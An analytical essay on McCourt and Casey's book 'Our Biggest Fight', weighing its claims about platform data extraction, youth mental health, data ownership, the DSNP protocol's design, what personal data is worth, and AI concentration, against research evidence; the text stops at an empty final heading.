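# Frank McCourt's "Our Biggest Fight": its argument and proposals

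## The book and its account of what went wrong with the internet

*Our Biggest Fight: Reclaiming Liberty, Humanity, and Dignity in the Digital Age* is a manifesto about the internet by the American businessman Frank H. McCourt Jr. and the journalist Michael J. Casey. Crown published it on March 12, 2024. McCourt and Casey argue that a few companies hold the personal data of nearly everyone who goes online and use it to steer what people see and do, and that this is badly harming democratic societies. They don't think new laws alone can fix the problem, so they propose a new technical standard, the Decentralized Social Networking Protocol (DSNP), that would give people control over their own data and contacts.

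McCourt is the executive chairman of McCourt Global, a family firm with interests in real estate, sports, technology and media. In 2010 and 2011, while he owned the Los Angeles Dodgers and was going through a very public divorce, the team's fans attacked him online. He told Confino (2024), in *What billionaire Frank McCourt saw online changed his life*, that he watched social media become "a weapon of character assassination". About ten years later he founded Project Liberty, which develops DSNP and campaigns for data rights. It is a $500 million initiative, according to Project Liberty's *Our Biggest Fight* page, and the book's proceeds go to its foundation. McCourt therefore funds the remedy he recommends. This is no reason to dismiss the remedy, but it may help explain why his diagnosis leads so directly to a protocol.

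Casey spent 18 years with Dow Jones, the financial news company. When the book came out, he was chief content officer of CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news outlet, and chairman of the Consensus conference, according to the literary agency Agence Eliane Benisti. His background shows in the plan, which Publishers Weekly's review *Our Biggest Fight* (2024) calls a "somewhat novel spin" on Web3, the movement to rebuild online services on blockchains (shared ledgers that no single company runs).

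*Our Biggest Fight* (McCourt and Casey, 2024) starts with the internet's "obsolete" design. The next four chapters, on rights, responsibilities, rewards and rules, each apply an idea from American political life to the internet. The sixth chapter discusses AI, which McCourt and Casey think makes the decision urgent, and the conclusion asks readers to take up the work.

A protocol is a shared technical standard that lets independent computers or programs work together. Examples are TCP/IP, which lets devices connect to one another, and HTTP, which lets a browser fetch a web page. No company owns either. The application layer is everything people use on top of that basic network. A platform is a service on the application layer, such as Facebook or TikTok, whose owner sets the rules and holds the users' data. Part of that data is the social graph, the record of whom a person is connected to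 and interacts with online.

### How an open network ended up in a few hands

*Our Biggest Fight* traces the internet's problems to the application layer rather than the physical network beneath it, and says they began after the World Wide Web arrived in the 1990s. According to the extract of the introduction printed in Deseret News, the physical network still has more or less the decentralized structure that university computer scientists gave it in the 1970s.

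Their explanation of why it began there is the most original part of the diagnosis. The internet's founders gave every connected machine, such as a laptop or a television, an IP address so that data could reach it. This gave the machine an identity on the network, but its owner had none, as the authors write in an article for Time. That hardly mattered for two decades. Then ordinary people came online in the 1990s and began sending one another money, and somebody had to verify their identities. Companies took on the job, which also let them collect whatever data passed through them.

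That account explains quite well why logins belong to companies, but not why the companies went on to build profiles of everybody. Banks also check identities, but they don't run feeds. *Our Biggest Fight* itself traces the business of profiling to Google in the early 2000s, when people could use its search engine without logging in. The missing identity layer gave companies an opportunity to profile people, but their motive came from advertising, and a protocol that adds the layer doesn't automatically remove that motive.

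*Our Biggest Fight* takes its account of online advertising from Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard professor who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). The book calls this business the data extraction model, in which a company records what users do, uses the record to predict and steer their behaviour, and sells advertisers access to them. According to the book, Facebook turned this into a loop. Suppose a user stops scrolling to read a furious post about the local school board. Facebook records the pause, and its data scientists compare it with millions of others to learn what text, images or sounds hold the attention of similar users. Engineers then adjust the ranking algorithm, the software that chooses what appears in the feed, to show more of the same. The user stays longer, sees more advertisements, and leaves behind more pauses, clicks and replies for the company to learn from.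 Facebook internally called the engagement it sought "meaningful social interactions". The opening chapter adds that companies discovered engagement comes most easily when people "are triggered", so the loop ends up relying on anger.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is about as direct a test of how well the steering works as anyone outside the company could run. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one, chosen at random, and 4,965 people finished. Among those who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between people). It also moved their policy priorities in a conservative direction by 0.11 standard deviations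 and their views on the war in Ukraine towards the Kremlin's by 0.12, but did not change their party allegiance. Switching the algorithm off for people already used to it changed none of these opinions. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this is because the algorithm had led people to follow activist accounts, which they kept following afterwards.

The X experiment supports the book's claim that platforms steer people, and some of the effect outlasts the algorithm. But *Our Biggest Fight* draws a much bigger conclusion than an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation can support. It says that platforms have stripped people of agency, the capacity to set the course of their own lives, and repeats Zuboff's view that the model takes away free will. The experiment's results look like the kind of influence a partisan newspaper might hope to have, not a loss of agency or free will.

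To convey the scale of the surveillance, *Our Biggest Fight* cites a 2016 report by the investigative newsroom ProPublica for the claim that Facebook collected "an average of 52,000 data points on each of its users". That figure is wrong. The report, *Facebook Doesn't Tell Users Everything It Really Knows About Them*, contains no such average. ProPublica's reporters had built a browser extension that showed people the interest categories Facebook had put them in and let them pass the list on. The reporters pooled the lists and counted 52,235 different categories, according to the dataset page, ProPublica's *Facebook Ad Categories*. The total counts categories across everyone who took part, including "Pretending to Text in Awkward Situations", and doesn't show how many applied to any one person.

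The same ProPublica report has better evidence for the authors' case. Its reporters also downloaded 29,000 categories that Facebook offered to advertisers and found that nearly 600 came from commercial data brokers, many of them about household income and assets. Facebook included none of the brokers' information in the interests it showed users.

### Digital feudalism

*Our Biggest Fight* calls the resulting order digital feudalism. It says that most people before the Enlightenment were subjects who owed service to the lord whose land they worked, and that Americans became citizens with rights and a vote. Online, it argues, people are subjects again, because they produce valuable data on platforms that someone else owns, under terms that almost nobody reads and that the owner can change. The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis has a similar idea, which he calls technofeudalism.

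The comparison of users to serfs partly fits. Users have no vote on a platform's rules, and most of the money their data earns goes to others. But a Facebook user can delete the account at any time, while a serf could not lawfully leave.

Someone who leaves Facebook loses their connections there with cousins, old classmates and the parents' group at school, unless all of them move too. McCourt compares this to changing phone companies. He told Confino that people once hesitated to switch because they would lose their number and have to contact everyone they knew, and that competition came when they could keep their number.

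There is good evidence that other users keep people on social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked American college students to put prices on TikTok and Instagram, with real money at stake. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), their summary for the Brookings Institution, gives the results for more than 1,000 students. TikTok users would pay $55 on average to have the app for four weeks, but the same users would pay $24 to have it switched off for the whole campus, themselves included. The most common reason they gave for using it anyway was the fear of missing out.

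The students keep one another from leaving, and the company profits from it, which isn't quite how a feudal lord operates. Fear of missing out is also different from losing an address book, the problem portable phone numbers solved.

A court ruling further weakened the analogy. On November 18, 2025, a federal judge rejected the US Federal Trade Commission's monopoly case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) explains that the court found Meta has no monopoly now because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. People moved a lot of their time between these apps during outages, during India's ban on TikTok and in an experiment that paid them to switch, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *Meta "Holds No Monopoly" And Defeats FTC Antitrust Lawsuit*.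 Content from friends is also a smaller part of both apps than it was. Americans spend only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time on it, according to court figures reported by SpaceDaily.

McCourt could answer that time is a poor measure of what people lose by leaving, since seven percent of a person's Instagram use might be the only part they would miss. He could also say that someone who swaps Instagram for TikTok has only moved from one data extraction business to another. Both replies seem right, but they support the idea that people depend on a class of companies that all work the same way, not the picture of a serf tied to one estate.

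### Is the internet the "primary cause"?

The introduction's boldest claim is that the internet, as it now works, is the "primary cause of a pervasive unease" in the United States and other democracies. The book then blames the internet for rising youth suicide, toxic politics, talk of secession, armed guards at school board meetings and the failure to stop the fentanyl trade. Supporting this claim requires showing that the internet contributes to these problems and that it contributes more than anything else does. Nearly all the evidence, in the book and elsewhere, concerns only the first point.

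Their most detailed case is about young people. McCourt and Casey (2024) cite figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Billionaire Frank McCourt says the surgeon general is only half right*, an extract from the rights chapter printed in Fortune. Suicides among people aged 10 to 24 rose 62 percent between 2007 and 2021, after holding steady from 2001 to 2007. In a separate CDC survey, 57 percent of high school girls reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in 2021, up from 36 percent in 2011.

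*Our Biggest Fight* acknowledges that many studies of individual teenagers find only a weak link between social media and mental illness, and responds with an argument from the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. If Instagram were harmful, a 12-year-old girl who spent five hours a day on it in 2011, while most of her friends weren't online, would do worse than her friends, and quitting would help. In 2015, with nearly all the girls on Instagram and nobody meeting in person much, she would lose touch with everyone if she quit, and might feel worse. Haidt calls this a cohort effect because it falls on a whole group of young people, including those who never open an account. He also calls it a trap because each girl may be worse off quitting alone, though all would be better off if everyone quit.

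This argument explains how studies could find weak effects even if the harm is great, since comparing heavy users with non-users will understate the damage if both suffer. But weak findings are just as compatible with little harm, and researchers have to compare whole groups to tell which is true. McCourt and Casey skip that step. They write that readers who accept the analysis will recognize that evidence of a causal link is "often incontrovertible". The 62 percent rise they cite also starts in 2007, while in Haidt's own example most of the girl's friends weren't yet online in 2011, so whatever part of the rise came in those first four years needs some other explanation.

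"Incontrovertible" is a fair word for certain individual cases. The chapter opens with a 16-year-old from Mississippi who died by suicide in 2022, hours after a scammer on Instagram began blackmailing him with a sexual recording. The connection there is clear without statistics. Haidt himself, with his collaborator Zach Rausch, now separates this sort of harm from the larger trend. In a chapter of the *World Happiness Report 2026*, edited by Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), they conclude that social media is not safe for adolescents. They are more careful about whether it drove the rise in mental illness after 2010, writing that their evidence doesn't prove this but makes it "much more plausible".

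The experiments they cite are useful evidence. In a meta-analysis of 32 randomized trials with 5,544 participants, people who cut down on social media ended up 0.19 standard deviations less depressed and 0.28 less anxious than those who carried on. Another meta-analysis, by the psychologist Chris Ferguson, covered 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch object that it combined breaks of a day or two, when people may feel something like withdrawal, with longer breaks that helped.

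Studies that follow teenagers over several years also link heavier social media use to later depressive symptoms. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, published in 2026, surveyed 1,195 young people in Melbourne every year. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, an estimated 6.3 more in every 100 had high depressive symptoms a year later than among those who used it for less than an hour. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* followed 2,350 pupils in London. Those who spent over three hours a day on social networks at age 11 or 12 had 47 percent higher odds of more severe depressive symptoms at 13 to 15 than those who spent half an hour or less. Both studies adjusted for other differences between the children, but neither could randomly assign how much time they spent on social media.

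If, as the cohort argument holds, quitting alone may leave a girl worse off, the people in the trials who cut down alone shouldn't have improved, but on average they did. A few weeks of less Instagram may be too mild a test of dropping out of a school's whole social life. Still, the trials are better evidence that social media does harm than that quitting alone is as damaging as Haidt's example suggests.

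*The effect of municipality-level social media use on youth mental health* (Tveit and Biele, 2025) compared whole groups of young people in Norway, using 40,014 survey responses from 528 school-year cohorts in 181 municipalities. It tested whether cohorts that used more social media became more anxious or depressed one to three years later. There was a small effect among boys, for whom an extra hour of average daily use was associated with a rise in anxiety of 0.09 points on a four-point scale. The study found no effect among girls, and Haidt's argument is mostly about girls. This does not refute his argument, because girls' average use differed little between municipalities and no municipality was offline, so the study can't show what Norway would be like without social media.

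Other group comparisons are more favorable to Haidt. Facebook spread across American colleges from 2004, and students' mental health worsened after it arrived on each campus, though only by about 0.09 standard deviations, a figure from WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* commentary. Another chapter of the *World Happiness Report* covers survey data from 30 European countries, in which internet use was associated with higher wellbeing when few of a person's peers used social media and with lower wellbeing when many did. This is roughly the pattern a cohort effect would produce.

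The cleanest test would be for everyone to quit social media at once. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, appeared to be such a test, but most of the teenagers stayed, so no one has yet seen what happens when a whole cohort leaves. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that University of Newcastle researchers tracked 408 adolescents and found more than 85 percent of the under-16s still on the restricted platforms three months later. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the country's internet regulator found account ownership had fallen only from 52 to 42 percent.

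The strongest evidence against the word "primary" is geographical. Helliwell and colleagues report that since 2006–2010 young people's wellbeing has fallen, both absolutely and relative to adults', only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Young people in the rest of the world use social media about as much, and Latin America combines heavy use with high youth wellbeing. School also seems to matter more than social media. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a weak and a strong sense of belonging at school is four times the gap between heavy and light social media users. The editors conclude that heavy use is "an important part of the explanation" in some countries, which is a serious charge against the platforms but a much weaker one than the book makes.

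The measured effects on political hostility are smaller still. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Each person got either the platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which did things like promote posts that appeal across party lines or add reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party compared with one's own, by about 0.03 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth towards each party, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the change undid about two and a half years of growth. The extension worked only on desktop computers and didn't change anyone else's feed, and the researchers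 expect a larger effect if a platform made the change for all its users. They found no effect on wellbeing or on support for partisan violence.

One result of that experiment doesn't fit the book's account of the feedback loop. People with the alternative feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. If anger were always the best way to hold attention, people with a calmer feed should have spent less time on X as well.

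## Data as part of the person, and a protocol to give people control of it

McCourt and Casey base their remedy on the claim that personal data is part of the person. In the extract printed in Deseret News, they write that "your data is you" and that people who accept a platform's terms have therefore surrendered their "personhood", or standing as free individuals, to it. McCourt uses the word almost as a replacement for "data". In RadicalxChange's *Frank McCourt*, a podcast interview, he says that platforms scrape "our personhood in the digital age".

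*Our Biggest Fight* argues, roughly, that free people have authority over their own bodies and minds, which nobody else may use without permission. Devices now record much of a person's life. McCourt, in his interview with Confino, called this record "our lived archive". Companies use it to choose what to show people. On this view, whoever controls the archive therefore has power over the person, and taking it without permission wrongs them much as using their body without permission would.

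DNA is McCourt's clearest example for his claim that data is part of a person, because it comes from the body, describes the body, and can't be changed after a leak. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, the genetic data of about 15 million customers went up for sale with the company. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, eventually bought the company. *23andMe and Your Data* (McCourt, 2025) calls such data "precious extensions of ourselves".

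But DNA is an awkward example for anyone who wants each person to own their data outright. Joy (2024) points out in *What Will Happen to Your Data?* that people who send their DNA to a testing company effectively send their relatives' DNA too. A woman shares about half of her DNA with her sister, who never agreed to the test, so the sister has a claim on that data that she doesn't have on the woman's kidney.

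Ownership also raises the question of what people may do with their data. In the same short piece, McCourt calls the trade in genetic data "tragic and immoral" and complains that customers "don't see a dime" from the drugs it helps to develop. If data is like a part of the body, selling it should trouble us in the same way as selling a kidney, which US law forbids, but if it is property, the only problem is the price. McCourt treats it as both. In October 2025 he told a conference that personal data is "our digital DNA", a human right "and also a property right", according to the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman's notes, *Frank McCourt on the value of personal data*.

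A lawsuit in Illinois suggests where treating data as property can lead. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, scraped billions of photos of people's faces, and Illinois residents sued under the state's biometric privacy law. The company offered to settle by giving them a small share of its stock, which would make them money only if the company did well. The technology blog Pluralistic (2024) uses the offer to show what goes wrong when privacy becomes something people can sell instead of a right nobody may violate.

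### Privacy, ownership, portability and interoperability

McCourt and Casey promise people four things that are easy to confuse. Privacy limits who can learn about a person and what they may do with that knowledge. Ownership is the right to keep others away from something and to sell it. Portability lets people take their data from one service to another, and interoperability lets users on different services reach one another continuously.

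In the extract published as Built In's *What If We Lived in an Open Data Economy?* (2024), the book describes a better internet where people decide who sees their posts, own their social graph and the right to "monetize" it, carry their contacts from app to app, and use apps that all exchange data with one another. In *What it Will Take to Un-Break the Internet*, McCourt moves from ownership to interoperability to portability within a few sentences, as though having one meant having the others.

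Interoperability, portability, ownership and privacy don't always come together. Email is interoperable, since a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user, but nobody can move a Gmail address to Outlook. Facebook lets people download an archive of their posts, which gives them some portability but no interoperability, because friends can't send messages to the archive. Someone who sells their medical records exercises ownership but loses privacy.

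These goods sometimes conflict. *Blown To Bits* (Abelson, Ledeen and colleagues, 2021) recounts how about 270,000 people installed a Facebook personality quiz made by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan, which gave it access to their contacts. Facebook later estimated that data on up to 87 million people had reached the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica this way. The people who took the quiz had, in a sense, agreed to carry their social graph to another app, but their friends had not given permission.

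LinkedIn made the opposite choice in December 2026, when it stopped letting users download their connections' email addresses, job titles and employers, according to *Whose Data Is It, Anyway?* (Battelle, 2026). LinkedIn says it wants to protect people from spam and the resale of their details. Battelle notes that the change also keeps users coming back to LinkedIn and keeps the data away from AI agents they might want to give it to. Both explanations can be true, because an address book contains other people's data.

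Ownership is a poor fit for data that involves more than one person. If Maya and Ben are friends on Facebook, the friendship is a fact about both of them. If each owns that fact outright, either can stop the other from taking it elsewhere, and Maya needs the consent of everyone she knows to move her contacts. If Maya can move the record of their friendship without Ben's consent, Ben doesn't own the data about himself.

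Two of the book's principles conflict over who owns a group photograph. In the Built In extract, people own "whatever digital content you create", which gives the picture to whoever took it. But if data about a person is part of that person, everyone in the picture has a claim to it. Joy passes on sensible advice, called "data kindness", to ask before posting pictures of a sibling's family. This is a matter of manners, and people can follow it without settling who owns the picture.

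Ownership of inferences is even harder to settle. McCourt and Casey repeat the saying that Facebook knows you are going to break up with your partner before you do. Such a prediction would be about one user, but it would come from the behaviour of millions of other people and from software the company wrote. Wheeler (2018) reports in *Root of the Matter* that companies claim to own the information they hold on these grounds, because they collected, combined and processed it. The user's claim to own the prediction looks weak, and it is unclear what owning a false prediction would mean. She has a much better claim to see it, correct it, or stop the company from selling it to a dating app.

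People can have all of those rights without owning their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people see, delete and move much of their data without declaring it their property. Whitt (2021) would treat personal data as a flow that individuals and communities look after as stewards, with help from "digital fiduciaries", intermediaries with a legal duty to act in their interest. The sociologist James Rule does propose a narrow property right. As the Social Science Research Council summarizes it, no company could profit from data about a person without that person's permission.

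McCourt and Casey could give up the word "own" and lose less than they might fear. In their article for Time, they describe the goal as letting people choose who may use their posts and the data about them, and "under what terms". This is a demand for control, which the personhood argument supports fairly well.

### Did anyone ever own a phone number?

McCourt's comparison with phone numbers draws on his family's experience helping to build RCN, a telephone and internet company founded in 1993. In an article for The Information, he and Casey credit the Telecommunications Act of 1996 with letting customers "keep" their numbers when changing provider. But McCourt spoke to Confino of people's "visceral emotional reaction to owning a phone number", and *Rescue Us From Our Digital Overlords*, The American Spectator's favorable review of the book, describes the Act as having given users "ownership"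 of their numbers rather than merely the right to keep them.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires local carriers to offer number portability, which it defines as customers' ability to "retain" their existing numbers when they switch carriers, but it didn't give customers ownership of those numbers. It put numbering under the authority of the Federal Communications Commission, which treats phone numbers as a public resource that carriers don't own either.

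The phone number analogy supports portability well but does not support ownership. Customers wanted to be able to switch carriers without having to give everyone they knew a new number, and they got that without the number becoming their property.

Switching was also easy because customers could still call people on every other network, since the Act requires carriers to connect with one another. Without that rule, a customer who kept her number would be like someone who joins a new social app with a list of 300 friends and no way to reach them. Congress imposed both duties by law, so McCourt's favorite precedent is a regulation, although he told Confino he doesn't believe the government can "regulate us out of this mess".

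### How DSNP works

DSNP is an attempt to give social media both halves. It is a published specification of the operations that any compatible system must offer. It was first released in 2021 and has been at version 1.3.0 since September 2024. Its designers intended it to run on a blockchain, and the one official system is Frequency, a blockchain attached to a larger network called Polkadot.

To create an identity, Maya starts with a pair of cryptographic keys. She keeps the private key and uses it to sign whatever she does, and anyone can check her signature with the public key. Frequency records the public key next to a new number, which is her identifier. Anyone can see the number and the key that goes with it. Under the DSNP specification, nobody may require her real name to create the identity. In DSNP's *Identity* chapter, owning an identity means only controlling its identifier.

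**Authorizing an app.** A new user like Maya will often authorize an app while creating an account, though she could do it later. Project Liberty Labs' *Getting the Login Result from SIWF* explains that one transaction can do both. The authorization, which the specification calls a delegation, states which kinds of post the app may publish for her and which lists it may change. Frequency stores it publicly, so anyone can look up which apps Maya has authorized. Frequency's *Account Service*, a set of tools for developers, includes a request that does this.

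A delegation is permission to write on someone's behalf. Reading needs no permission, because anyone on the network can fetch any user's stored data, though some of it is encrypted. According to Project Liberty Labs' *Sign In With Frequency Developer Documentation and Tools*, an app may also ask Maya at sign-in for her private graph and a verified email address or phone number. If she shares them, the app has identifying information about her even though she can remain anonymous on the protocol.

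When Maya follows Ben publicly, Frequency stores his number and the time in a list that anyone can read. If she follows him privately, it stores an encrypted entry that even Ben can't read, though observers can still see that she changed her private list. For a mutual friendship, each of them keeps an encrypted half, along with a short public code that only the two of them can work out from their keys. Ben can look for the code in Maya's list to confirm that she counts him as a friend, but strangers see only meaningless characters.

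This neatly answers the question of who owns a friendship. Maya and Ben each control their own statement that the other is a friend, but neither controls the fact that they are friends. The press accounts also slightly overstate how private the data is. A newspaper column reproduced by McCourt Global describes the social graph as sitting with a third party "who can't see the data being stored". That is true of private follows and connections, but anyone can see the public ones.

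When Maya publishes a post, its text goes on an ordinary web server. The app then writes an announcement containing her number, the post's web address and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It bundles this with other announcements into a file of up to 131,072 entries and puts the file on IPFS, a network that finds files by their fingerprints. Frequency stores only a pointer to the file, with the file's length and the identity of the app that sent it. If the web server fails, readers can use a copy from anywhere else, because they can check it against the hash.

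The specification defines posts, replies and reactions only as public messages, so an app would need some other way to fulfill the book's promise that "you decide who sees your content". Maya also cannot delete an announcement. She can publish a "tombstone", which marks the post as withdrawn for apps, but the original announcement and any copies of the text remain.

Maya doesn't like the app and withdraws its authorization. From then on it can't post for her or edit her lists, but everything it has already published stays valid unless she tombstones each item individually.

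The app also keeps whatever it has copied. That could include her posts, her phone number, the private graph she let it see, and its own record of where she paused while scrolling. If she gave it the key to her private graph, it could go on reading new versions until she changed the key. Only a contract or a law, not DSNP, could make the company erase any of this or stop it from selling the data. DSNP also has no record type for pauses or viewing time, so the data that the data extraction model relies on never comes under the protocol's control.

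To move to another app, Maya signs in with the same key and authorizes the new app, which then reads her follows from Frequency. Her followers don't have to do anything, because they follow her number and it hasn't changed. The old app can't block any of this. She can't bring along friends who are only on Facebook, since they have no DSNP identifiers to follow.

Other open protocols offer some of the same freedom. ActivityPub, which Mastodon uses, passes messages between independent servers, and a user's address includes the name of their server, as an email address does. Mastodon users who move can take their followers if the old server supports the move, but their old posts stay behind. The AT Protocol, which Bluesky uses, gives each account a permanent identifier kept separately from the server that hosts its data, so users can change servers and keep their posts and follows without relying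 on a blockchain.

DSNP and ActivityPub overlap, since both use the Activity Streams vocabulary for posts. DSNP's main advantage is that the follow list doesn't depend on any one host and that people can encrypt it, whereas follows on Bluesky are public. But storing data on a blockchain is expensive, so DSNP keeps the posts themselves elsewhere. For someone who only wants to leave an app and keep their followers, the AT Protocol works about as well and is simpler.

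### What a person's data would earn

McCourt and Casey also expect people to make money from their data. "We're the ones with the data," they write in a passage quoted by Confino, and businesses that want it "should offer us something in return". McCourt went much further at the October 2025 conference. According to Zuckerman's notes, he said that if people owned their data and the companies didn't, it "could be the largest redistribution of wealth in history".

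Meta reported advertising revenue of $131.9 billion in 2023, the figure Confino gives, and about $196 billion in 2025, its latest full year. About 3.58 billion people used at least one of its apps on an average day in December 2025.

$196 billion ÷ 3.58 billion people ≈ $55 per person per year

That is about $4.60 a month, an upper bound on what today's advertising could pay the average user. To pay it, Meta would have to give users all of its advertising revenue, leaving none for its apps, data centers and staff. Meta would also earn some of that revenue without personal data, because advertisers pay to reach people even when they know little about them. The amount varies widely by country. Advertisers pay several times as much for an American's attention as for an Indian's, so some users could earn well over $55 a year and most would earn less.

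McCourt argues that people's data must be valuable because tech companies are worth trillions of dollars. But a company worth $1.5 trillion with as many users as Meta is worth about $420 per user. That is a one-time amount, and it includes the value of the company's software and buildings.

He also insists that each person's data is worth something individually and not just in aggregate. It probably is, but a single user has almost no bargaining power, since losing one person in 3.58 billion would barely affect Meta. Groups could do better, and the book allows for users to trade their data together, according to The American Spectator's review. People might also sell more useful information than their browsing history. Someone who says they want to buy a car this month is worth more to a car dealer than someone an algorithm identifies as a likely buyer, so advertisers might pay more than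 they do today for such statements. The extra money would be welcome to some people, but it seems unlikely to amount to a historic redistribution of wealth.

### Would control make people kinder?

The promise of a healthier public life matters more to the book's larger hopes than the money does. The Publishers Weekly reviewer found it "foggy" how data privacy would produce the "prosocial internet" McCourt describes, in which people have reasons to form useful connections and work together. Someone with full control of their data can still use it to abuse a stranger.

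In their best reply, McCourt and Casey concede that last point. They write in the Built In extract that "bad actors will still do bad things" and that scams, conspiracy theories and toxic behaviour will continue, but they say the incentive would change. In a passage Todd quotes in *The race to build a better internet*, they describe platforms keeping people on each political side in agreement with one another and at odds with the other side, because advertisers prize the "highly engaged audiences" this creates. Without a few dominant platforms whose algorithms reward extreme views, they expect more room for moderate voices.

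One DSNP feature, signed labels, could help directly. A fact-checking organization can attach a label to a post, and developers who trust the organization can have their apps show a warning. Labels can also be used to vouch that an account belongs to a human being. But each app's developer chooses which labels to trust and how to rank the feed. The specification doesn't prevent a company from building an app on DSNP, tracking what its users linger over, and selling advertisements next to the angriest posts.

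The reply therefore depends on competition. Because users could leave easily, an app that made them miserable would lose them to a better one. That is plausible for people who know what is making them miserable and want less of it, but less plausible where a calmer feed is also slightly duller. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the feeds that reduced hostility also slightly reduced the time users spent on Facebook and Reddit. A DSNP app funded by advertising would lose money by using such a feed, just as Facebook would.

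## What the book says about AI

In their sixth chapter, "Enter AI: It's Decision Time", McCourt and Casey argue that the internet's redesign can't wait. They had already described the algorithms that rank social media feeds as "a form of artificial intelligence" in the opening chapter. Here they turn to generative AI, which writes text and makes images rather than sorting what people have already posted, and they expect its power to "eclipse" that of the feed algorithms. They also write that Goldman Sachs estimates it "will replace 300 million jobs", which overstates the bank's finding. Goldman estimated in 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and it expected the technology to help many of those workers rather than replace them.

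The chapter warns, according to The American Spectator, that generative AI could tighten the big technology companies' grip on data until moving to another kind of internet becomes nearly impossible. McCourt makes the same case in his own summary of the book, where the five largest companies are "elbowing each other out of the way" to dominate what comes next. The argument has four steps:

1. Generative AI feeds on data.
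2. The largest platforms hold the most data.
3. AI will therefore deepen those platforms' control.
4. Once that happens, nobody will be able to change the internet's design, so people must choose soon.

### The kinds of data AI uses

Developers train language models largely on text copied from public web pages, not on the personal data that McCourt and Casey worry about. Companies without a big platform can copy that text too. OpenAI, for example, had neither a search engine nor a social network when it released ChatGPT in 2022.

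Project Liberty also objects to this copying, but its concern is for publishers, while the book's is for people whose private lives platforms have recorded. Project Liberty's *Who pays for the future of the web?* (2025) describes AI companies scraping websites, often without permission, and answering questions so fully that people no longer visit the sites. Traffic to the health site WebMD had fallen by half, leaving it with fewer readers to show advertisements to.

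DSNP would do little to stop scraping. A scraper could even use its public announcements as a list of pages to copy. If Maya wanted payment for the use of a post, the public record could help her show that the post was hers, but she would still need a law or a contract entitling her to the money.

Companies also buy text. News Corp made a $250 million deal with OpenAI in 2024, and The New York Times has a deal with Amazon. The seller is usually a company, even when the words are private. In October 2026, Google was proposing to pay $10 million for bankrupt Spirit Airlines' internal data, and lawmakers and unions were questioning the sale. The data includes 100 million emails and 500 million chats (IBTimes UK, *100M Emails, 500M Chats*, 2026).

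The sale is close to the wrong the book describes, because the people who wrote the messages aren't the ones selling them. But DSNP couldn't prevent it, since an airline's email doesn't pass through the protocol. The price also counts against McCourt's hope that data ownership would redistribute a great deal of wealth. Even if Google were paying only for the messages, it would be paying less than two cents for each.

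Synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate, doesn't require a large user base either. *Alex Karp was right* (Fish, 2026) recounts Anthropic's complaint that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to help train competing models. DSNP has no bearing on training data obtained this way.

The book's argument fits much better with the personal information an assistant picks up in use. Someone may tell a chatbot about a divorce, a rash and a plan to change jobs in one week. According to Zuckerman's notes, McCourt called this information "our AI context" at the October 2025 conference and compared it to the social graph. He said people should own it and be able to move it between platforms.

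DSNP could change only a small part of this. Maya could sign in to an assistant with her DSNP identity and let it see her private graph, but the protocol has no record type for an assistant's memories. Owning her context would also leave gaps. Fish, who runs a software company, points out that OpenAI's business contracts give customers ownership of what they send the model and what comes back, but don't mention the reasoning the model writes in between. Fish compares this to a consultant who answers a question about a client's finances and keeps the notebook of calculations.

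### Who leads in late 2026

Two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not run large platforms when the AI boom began. This suggests that personal data did not decide who won. If it had, Meta and Google should have been far ahead of everyone else. Project Liberty's 2025 newsletter names OpenAI, Meta AI, Perplexity and Anthropic as the companies now gathering the web's content into chatbots, and only Meta is among the old Big Five.

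The leaders don't have much of a head start, either. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, tend to trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. The three Chinese developers that Anthropic accuses of learning from Claude all release such models, and Fish describes learning from Claude as a way to skip much of the time and expense of building the same abilities from scratch. This makes a lasting monopoly on capable AI look unlikely as long as some companies keep giving their models away, though they could stop at any time.

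The cost of computing is a better argument for concentration than data is. Training and running the most advanced models takes so much computing that very few companies can afford it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own much of the computing capacity that newer companies rent, so they profit even when someone else's model is ahead. Downloading a large model doesn't help someone who can't afford the machines to run it.

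The older platforms can also offer an agent to people who already use their apps. Grantham-Philips (2026) reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* that downloads of Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in September 2026, have soared. Zuckerman thinks AI is "far more centralizing than social media", and he seems to be right as far as the cost of building it is concerned. So the book was right to predict that a few companies would dominate AI, but less accurate about which companies and why. Returning people's data to them would not lower the cost of computing.

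### Is the window closing?

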